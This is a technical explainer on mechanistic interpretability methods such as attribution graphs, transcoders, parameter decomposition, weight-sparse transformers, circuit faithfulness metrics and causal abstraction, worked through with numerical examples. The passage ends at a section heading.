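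Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

*ŷ*_ℓ = *D*_1→ℓ *a*_1 + … + *D*_ℓ→ℓ *a*_ℓ

Here *x*_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a*_ℓ holds the feature activations, and *ŷ*_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

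Transcoders can span layers because models often amplify the same information repeatedly as the residual stream grows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. This makes the path much easier to read, but it can also misrepresent the model. The per-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another in turn, an interaction that the cross-layer version omits even if it occurs in the original model.

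Training is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. Researchers can then reuse the transcoder on any number of prompts.

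### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output. The method starts with a replacement model, in which the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP output while the attention layers run as usual. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy words did not inflate the score.

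Part of the gap arises because each layer of the replacement model works from the slightly wrong results of earlier layers, so errors build up. The transcoder's reconstruction error for this model was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, it was 21.7% even with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token.

#### Correcting and freezing the model

The replacement disagrees with the original model half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining any one answer, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on that prompt and add the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant. For example, if one number in the output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, they add 0.8. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.

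They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because even if the transcoder had learned nothing, the error nodes would make up the difference.

#### Calculating the edges

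With attention and normalisation frozen, each active feature has a linear direct effect on the input of every later feature. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A* = *a*_*s* × *w*

where *a*_*s* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is what one unit of that activation adds to the input of *t* by all direct routes. These routes run through the residual stream and the attention heads but not through other features.

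Suppose a "Texas" feature on an earlier token has an activation of 4, and two attention heads carry its output to a "say Austin" feature on the last token. The first head has an attention weight of 0.5 and would pass on 0.6 per unit of activation at full attention, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The second contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. These add up to a total weight of 0.5, so the edge between the two features is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

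| Source | Edge to "say Austin" | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 45% |
| "Say a capital" | 1.5 | 34% |
| Error node | 0.6 | 14% |
| Another feature | −0.3 | 7% |

The edge weights add up to 3.8, which is the input to "say Austin" before its threshold is applied. A program finds these weights with a backward pass, as in attribution patching, but here the multiplication is exact because the slope is constant. It is exact only for the local replacement model, because a large change in the original model would also change the attention weights.

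The complete graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. An error node has edges leading out but none leading in, so a researcher who traces an output back to one can't trace it any further.

#### Pruning

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To choose which to keep, the method ignores the edges' signs and converts the size of each edge to a share of its target node's total input, as in the last column of the table. It then multiplies the shares along each path from a node to the output and adds the products to get the node's total influence. Suppose "say Austin" provides 60% of the input to the "Austin" logit and "Texas" provides the other 40% directly. Since "Texas" also provides 45% of the input to "say Austin", its total influence is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.67. Because the method ignores signs, a feature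 that works against the answer can also rank highly.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On one acronym prompt it left 55 nodes, but other pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers therefore group features with similar roles by hand into supernodes. For example, they can group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if all that matters is that the word starts with D.

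### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have found Texas first and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both led to "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct route, with positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

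To test whether the original model worked this way, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

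They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with features for California. They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This swap is better evidence than the inhibition experiments, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that city. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

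#### How much do the interventions confirm?

Setting features to zero, as in an ordinary ablation, often changes the output too little, so the researchers usually intervene more strongly by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. Zeroing may have too little effect partly because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism.

Some of the agreement is also built into the experiment. The researchers fix the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, keep attention frozen, and let the rest of the model run. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this makes the direct effect of one feature on the next nearly certain to match the graph. If A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, then inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically. The effects on C and the word are a real test of the graph. In the Dallas case, the changed answers are therefore stronger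 evidence than the weakening of "Texas".

For the problem 36 + 59, Haiku's graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when features were inhibited, but not what it would change to. The graph had one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still roughly right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the second number had replaced the first. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

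In a broader test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after the intervention.

#### How often does the method work?

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, which they describe as difficult to quantify. It is a different measure from the 50% match, which concerns a smaller model's outputs. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Reading a graph takes a trained person one to two hours, not counting the time to check it.

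### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention weights makes the graph's edges simple to calculate, but the graph then can't show why a head attends to one token rather than another. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked out that word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct.

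In one test, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind.

**Inactive features.** The graph includes only features that were active, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a familiar name suppresses them when the model doesn't know the answer, the model may make one up, and the graph will omit the features that should have stopped it. Dynamic slicing similarly misses conditions whose only effect is to keep a line from running. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people,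 but this requires some idea of what to look for.

A graph shows what happened on one prompt, and another prompt may use different features for the same task. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could give a general map, but many of the largest weights connect features that never seem to be active together, and so may never affect an output. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the map easier to understand, but hides cases where one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active. The general map worked best for addition, where the researchers could restrict it to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems.

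Features can be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder leaves less in the error nodes but splits general ideas into more pieces, which someone then has to group by hand.

### Which of these limits have later methods reduced?

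The clearest progress has been on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention by going back to the queries and keys it compares. Since both come from the residual stream, the researchers can write each as a sum of features and multiply out the pairs to get the head's score for two positions, before the softmax step:

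score = sum over all pairs of (*q*_*i* × *k*_*j* × *w*_*ij*) + bias and error terms

Here *q*_*i* is the activation of a feature at the position that attends, *k*_*j* is the activation of a feature at the position it may attend to, and *w*_*ij* is the head's weight for that pair. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

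On the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough. They suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

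For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option containing 1945. Experiments that moved these features to other options supported this explanation. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid the information coming from other tokens.

The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence for another plausible explanation, that Haiku first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

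This approach loses some of the simplicity of transcoders. If each layer has 10 heads, an effect can pass through it in 11 ways, counting the residual stream, so 11⁵ (about 161,000) routes connect two features five layers apart. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for small changes. The method also has no automatic way to find what kept a head from attending somewhere else.

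Similar tools now exist for small open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, announced attribution graphs with attention for Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed the method, which replaces attention layers as well as MLPs. Its attention replacement comes from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which swaps a layer's heads for a much larger number of simpler ones. Few of these heads are active at once, and each moves information along a single direction. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can see which pairs of features made each of these heads attend where it did.

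*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead works without a replacement model. It searches the original attention heads for the signals that cause them to attend to a given token. The method needs only one forward pass per prompt and no transcoder.

Progress on error nodes looks slower. The replacement score measures the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that fixes the total number of active features across all layers instead of fixing the number in each layer. With 360 active features per token, this raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04. A second score, which gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features, rose by only 0.008.

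Researchers have also extended the graphs to new kinds of model. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that process images, but still builds a separate graph for each prompt and relies on people to work out the final circuit. None of these methods solves the problem of inactive features.

### Decomposing the weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are separate networks that imitate parts of a model. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that researchers should look for a network's mechanisms in its weights because training encodes them there.

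A matrix of four weights is enough to show the idea:

```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

Suppose the network only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The full matrix turns (1, 1) into (4, 4). The left-hand part alone also gives (4, 4), and the right-hand part gives (0, 0). The full matrix turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), all of which comes from the right-hand part. The output for each input therefore depends on only one part, and removing the other doesn't change it.

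No single weight corresponds to either part. Setting the top-left 3 to zero changes both outputs, to (1, 4) and (−1, −2). The matrix could also be split into its top and bottom rows, but then each input would need both parts.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains a set of parts to add up to the network's original weights. Each part must be simple, and only a few should be needed on any input. The method uses attribution scores to choose those few, then trains the parts so that the chosen ones can reproduce the network's behaviour without the rest. As long as the parts add up closely to the original weights, the method doesn't need an error term like the one added back with a transcoder.

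But every part is as large as the network, so 100 parts of a billion-parameter model would need 100 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs far fewer because it uses much simpler pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, one piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The method also learns to predict how important each piece is on a given input, whereas the earlier method always chose a fixed number of parts. During training, it scales down the pieces it predicts to be unimportant by random amounts and penalises any resulting change in the output.

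Removing pieces at random can miss harmful combinations. If the method marks 20 pieces as unimportant, there are about a million ways to remove some of them, and perhaps only a few would damage the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), led by the interpretability company Goodfire, searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the pieces so that those removals do less. This is a much stricter test than removing parts one at a time.

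The Goodfire paper applies the method to a language model and traces how the pieces interact to produce particular outputs. The resulting circuits are similar to attribution graphs but are built from pieces of the model's own weights. The paper describes the approach as promising but in need of more work, and it is too early to say whether these circuits will be easier to understand than those built from transcoder features.

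### Training with most weights at zero

Decomposition aims to separate a network into more traceable parts after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, aims to make the network easier to trace from the start by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training. Tracing an output back through two layers means considering a million paths if each neuron takes input from 1,000 others, but only 100 paths if each takes input from 10.

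The researchers compared sparse models with ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones. When the researchers instead removed only the few nodes in a circuit, performance on its task fell sharply. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

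The comparison leaves out the extra width and computation a sparse model needs to match a dense model's performance. A weight fixed at zero can't store anything, so a sparse model must be wider than a dense one to have as many usable weights. Today's hardware also multiplies full matrices much more efficiently than it skips scattered zeros. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes the sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". The sparse model that OpenAI released with Neuronpedia was trained only on Python code, and Lin and colleagues warn that the tool for exploring it has not been fully validated.

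In weight-sparse models, researchers can try to explain single weights. One project sets a weight to zero, measures how much the model's predictions change on many pieces of text, and looks for what the most affected texts have in common. The goal is a short program that predicts when the weight will matter. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The dense models used for comparison included Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, so the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in commercial products.

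To study existing dense models using sparse ones, the OpenAI researchers trained the two together with "bridges", which convert the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. A model that combines layers from both still predicts text well. A researcher could therefore find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to look for its counterpart in the dense one. But predicting text well doesn't guarantee that both models reach an answer in the same way, so the researcher would still have to test the circuit by intervening on the dense model.

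## How can a traced circuit be tested?

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit they traced in GPT-2 Small. Let *F* be the average logit difference on the task, *M* the full model, and *C* the circuit, which is run with everything outside it ablated. *C*∖*K* is the circuit with the set of components *K* ablated as well.

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
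- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of the circuit's components, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of the others for which |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*}))| is large, so every component matters in some situation.

Suppose a model has three parts. Its output is 1 if A or B works and 0 otherwise, and D does nothing.

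| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit is incomplete because ablating A reduces the circuit's output to 0, while the model still outputs 1 by using B. In the second circuit, A passes the minimality test when *K* contains B, because A alone then keeps the output at 1. D fails the test because removing it never changes the output, whatever else is missing.

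On the indirect-object task, the circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers scored better on faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the full model. But when Wang and colleagues ablated random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model often did much better than the simpler circuit.

The 26-head circuit passed those checks but failed a search that chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's.

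A circuit can also be tested by what it predicts about new inputs. This circuit finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice, so repeating both names should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, where "Mary" was the right answer. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence was about the other person instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

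### How much does the score depend on the ablation?

The circuit's faithfulness is usually given as 87%, meaning that it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured it in other ways that seem equally reasonable. The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when edge ablation kept the circuit's token positions separate, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and so did using activations from other prompts instead of averages.

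A circuit's score also depends on whether its logit difference is divided by the model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Dividing first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. On the real circuit, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

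It also did better on sentences that name the recipient second ("When John and Mary … John") than on those that name the recipient first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for four circuits found in GPT-2 by edge attribution patching. All four scored higher when the recipient came second. Even the circuit found using only recipient-first sentences scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on recipient-second ones. A faithfulness score therefore partly reflects the test sentences rather than the circuit.

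Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task a circuit is tested on. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, those averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit also needs the components that supply it. Researchers can use either method, but a circuit's score means little unless they say which one they used.

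It seems right to test a circuit defined by its edges on those edges. If a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C, a source-level test still keeps everything A sends, including what reaches C. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that source-level testing raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges.

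### Networks whose circuits are known

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so researchers also test their methods on networks built to run a known program. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a x", the outputs are 1, ½ and ⅔.

Even here, which edges belong to the circuit depends on the type of ablation. The network's attention head uses each token's position, which one edge carries to it from the input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit under that test. Under resample ablation it does not, because replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing when the positions are the same on every prompt.

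This explains why ACDC did badly on compiled networks when it used corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had scored it against the correct circuits for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored it against the correct circuits for resample ablation, ACDC recovered them perfectly, as did two other methods they had adapted to work on edges.

A perfect score on a compiled network may not carry over to ordinary models, whose weights come from training and are less tidy. InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses more realistic networks by training transformers to match a program. During training, researchers swap activations between runs and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program's would. They also penalise any effect from components that should not be involved. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model,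 but someone still chose the algorithm in advance, and a model trained only to predict text may not contain such a neat algorithm.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) combines both approaches in a benchmark with four tasks and five models, one of them from InterpBench. One track tests how well methods find the important components and connections. Ordinary models have no known circuit to compare with, so for them the track measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve. This avoids rewarding a method that does well at only one size. Attribution patching and methods that train a mask over the edges did best. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a form of EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, had the highest average.

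*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. A high rank on this track shows that a method finds circuits that are faithful under the benchmark's ablation, but not that those circuits are complete.

### How much do circuits vary?

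Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with another sample. They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

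They then built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56 over three tasks and three models, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The circuits varied more in two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 than in GPT-2 Small.

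Generating new prompts of the same kind gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrasing gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits are more robust to changes in wording than to the choice of sample. But they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement task, where the circuits were especially inaccurate in at least one model, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks.

The settings mattered even more. The table shows two circuits that EAP-IG found in the instruction-tuned Llama model for completing a year with a later one. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

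| Combining scores across prompts | Replacement value | Edges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Mean | 28 | 19% |
| Median | Corrupted activation | 10 | 20% |

The two circuits do about equally well but share only three edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. It would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. But the larger circuit also lacks seven of the smaller one's ten edges.

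On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 edges and errors of 69% or more. Different settings unsurprisingly produce different circuits when none of them works, and these cases provide little evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their circuits change when the prompts are resampled. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. But a stable circuit can still be wrong, since even a method that returned the same circuit for every task would achieve perfect overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method, CEAP, whose circuits overlap at least as much as those from EAP-IG but are not consistently more faithful.

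### Different circuits for the same behaviour

More prompts or better estimates would remove some of this variation. But some may exist because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. In that case, even unlimited data would not single one out.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that shows how it arises. A network takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and has six components:

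| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| *v*₆ | 0 |

The output is 1 if an odd number of the components are 1, and it always equals *x*₂. The component *v*₁ alone gives this output. So do *v*₂ and *v*₄ together, because flipping *x*₁ whenever the two inputs differ produces *x*₂. Replacing *v*₂ with *v*₃, *v*₄ with *v*₅, or both gives three more circuits. All five circuits are faithful on every input, and each needs all of its components. They represent two algorithms, since one copies *x*₂ and the others calculate it from *x*₁ and whether the two inputs differ. All five pass the completeness test, because setting any of a circuit's components to 0 changes its output on exactly the inputs where it changes the whole network's. Therefore, none of the three tests can show which algorithm the network "really"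 uses.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) searched for multiple explanations of the same behaviour in networks small enough to list every candidate. It found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and many ways to interpret a single circuit as an algorithm. One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the effects of interventions. Another is to add requirements until only one explanation is left, but then researchers must justify the requirements they chose.

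Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in trained language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers split the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurred in the training data, then ran ACDC three times on each band and on a mixed sample. The resulting 75 circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone comparing the diagrams would conclude that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

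But edges found for only one band also helped on the others. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands alone achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed between runs on the same band. ACDC seems to have chosen among interchangeable edges, just as it keeps whichever of two backups it tests second.

The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. In those six, the circuits differed both in their edges and in what they did. The language models might still treat rare tokens differently in ways these tests would miss, such as at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

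### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks. The researcher writes down the algorithm, decides which part of the network should hold each variable, and checks that changing a variable in the algorithm gives the same result as making the same change to the matching part of the network.

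Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing *s* = *a* + *b* and then *s* + *c*. On the input (1, 2, 3), *s* is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), *s* is 9. Setting *s* to 9 in the first run should give 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher patches the activations thought to hold *s* from the second run into the first and checks whether the network outputs 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted result. A network that always gets the sum right but adds *b* and *c* first would fail many of these swaps.

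A variable is rarely stored in one neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a rotation of the activation space to find the directions that behave most like the variable. On MIB's second track, which tests how well methods locate variables like *s*, DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to find a specified variable.

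#### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, including non-linear ones, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

The reason is clearest when the activations still contain the whole input. A flexible enough mapping can then recover *a* and *b* and add them itself, so that the sum appears to have been stored by the network. To set *s* to 9, it can search for activations that make the network answer 12. The test succeeds even though the mapping did the addition. Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear mappings on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task at all. The mappings still reached 100% accuracy when matching these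 models to an algorithm for the task.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as DAS does. This prevents most cases in which the mapping learns the answers itself, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that they always do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the question to generalisation, because a good description of a computation should help to predict what the system does in new cases. We would not expect a mapping that had only learned the answers to do that, though how much new data is enough to test it is a matter of judgement.

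In the 2025 competition, the methods that improved most on the second track used non-linear functions. These functions may have isolated variables that a rotation cannot, or they may have done some of the computation themselves. Running each method on a network with random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

### Can patching a direction activate a dormant pathway?

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching a single direction can change the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using.

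Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 on a prompt about Paris and −1 on one about Rome, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, though later layers would favour "Paris" if it were positive and "Rome" if it were negative. Now patch only the direction (1, 1), which gives the two neurons equal weight, from the Rome run into the Paris run:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
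|---|---|---|
| Paris run | 1 | 0 |
| Rome run | −1 | 0 |
| Part of the Paris run along (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Part of the Rome run along (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris run after the patch | 0 | −1 |

The second neuron is now −1, so the model answers "Rome". Replacing both neurons with their Rome values would have no effect, even though the patch makes this direction appear to store the city. The patch used information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output to activate one that had been inactive. DAS looks for directions with large effects, so it may well find one like this. Makelov and colleagues found an example in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task.

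Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger and others who developed DAS, published a reply in 2024. They argue that explanations most people would accept can also meet this definition of an illusion, so applying it would rule out good results along with bad ones. They also attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The two sides disagree about what should count as an illusion, but not about the arithmetic in the example. A researcher can guard against the simplest cases by patching the whole activation as well as the direction. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole activation has almost none, the result needs another explanation. This check is not conclusive, because the rest of the activation could also cancel a real effect.

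### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Causal tracing can be a poor guide to which layer to edit to change a fact. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle MLP layers recall facts, and their success in changing facts by editing one of those layers seemed to confirm the tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared, for each fact, how much restoring a layer had recovered the answer with how well an edit to that layer worked. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the two were almost uncorrelated. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success well, and adding the tracing result improved the prediction very little.

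One of the other kinds of edit tested closely resembles the tracing experiment, because the model has to give the right answer even when noise hides the subject. Tracing helped slightly more there, but the choice of layer was still a much better guide to how well the edit would work.

This means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the model recalls the fact at the edited layer, though it doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where recall happens. An editor can add a new answer to the residual stream at many layers, including ones that normally play no part in recalling the fact, just as a programmer can correct a wrong total by changing the line that prints it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit may work through a dormant pathway, because editing one fact in an MLP layer changes the layer's output along a single direction.

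Where an edit is made may still affect how well it lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues edited the components they had identified as looking up facts. Compared with edits to components chosen by their effect on the output, these edits held up better when the prompt took another form and were harder to reverse by further training. A good test of a claim about where a model stores something may therefore be whether an edit there also changes the answers to related questions.

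### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

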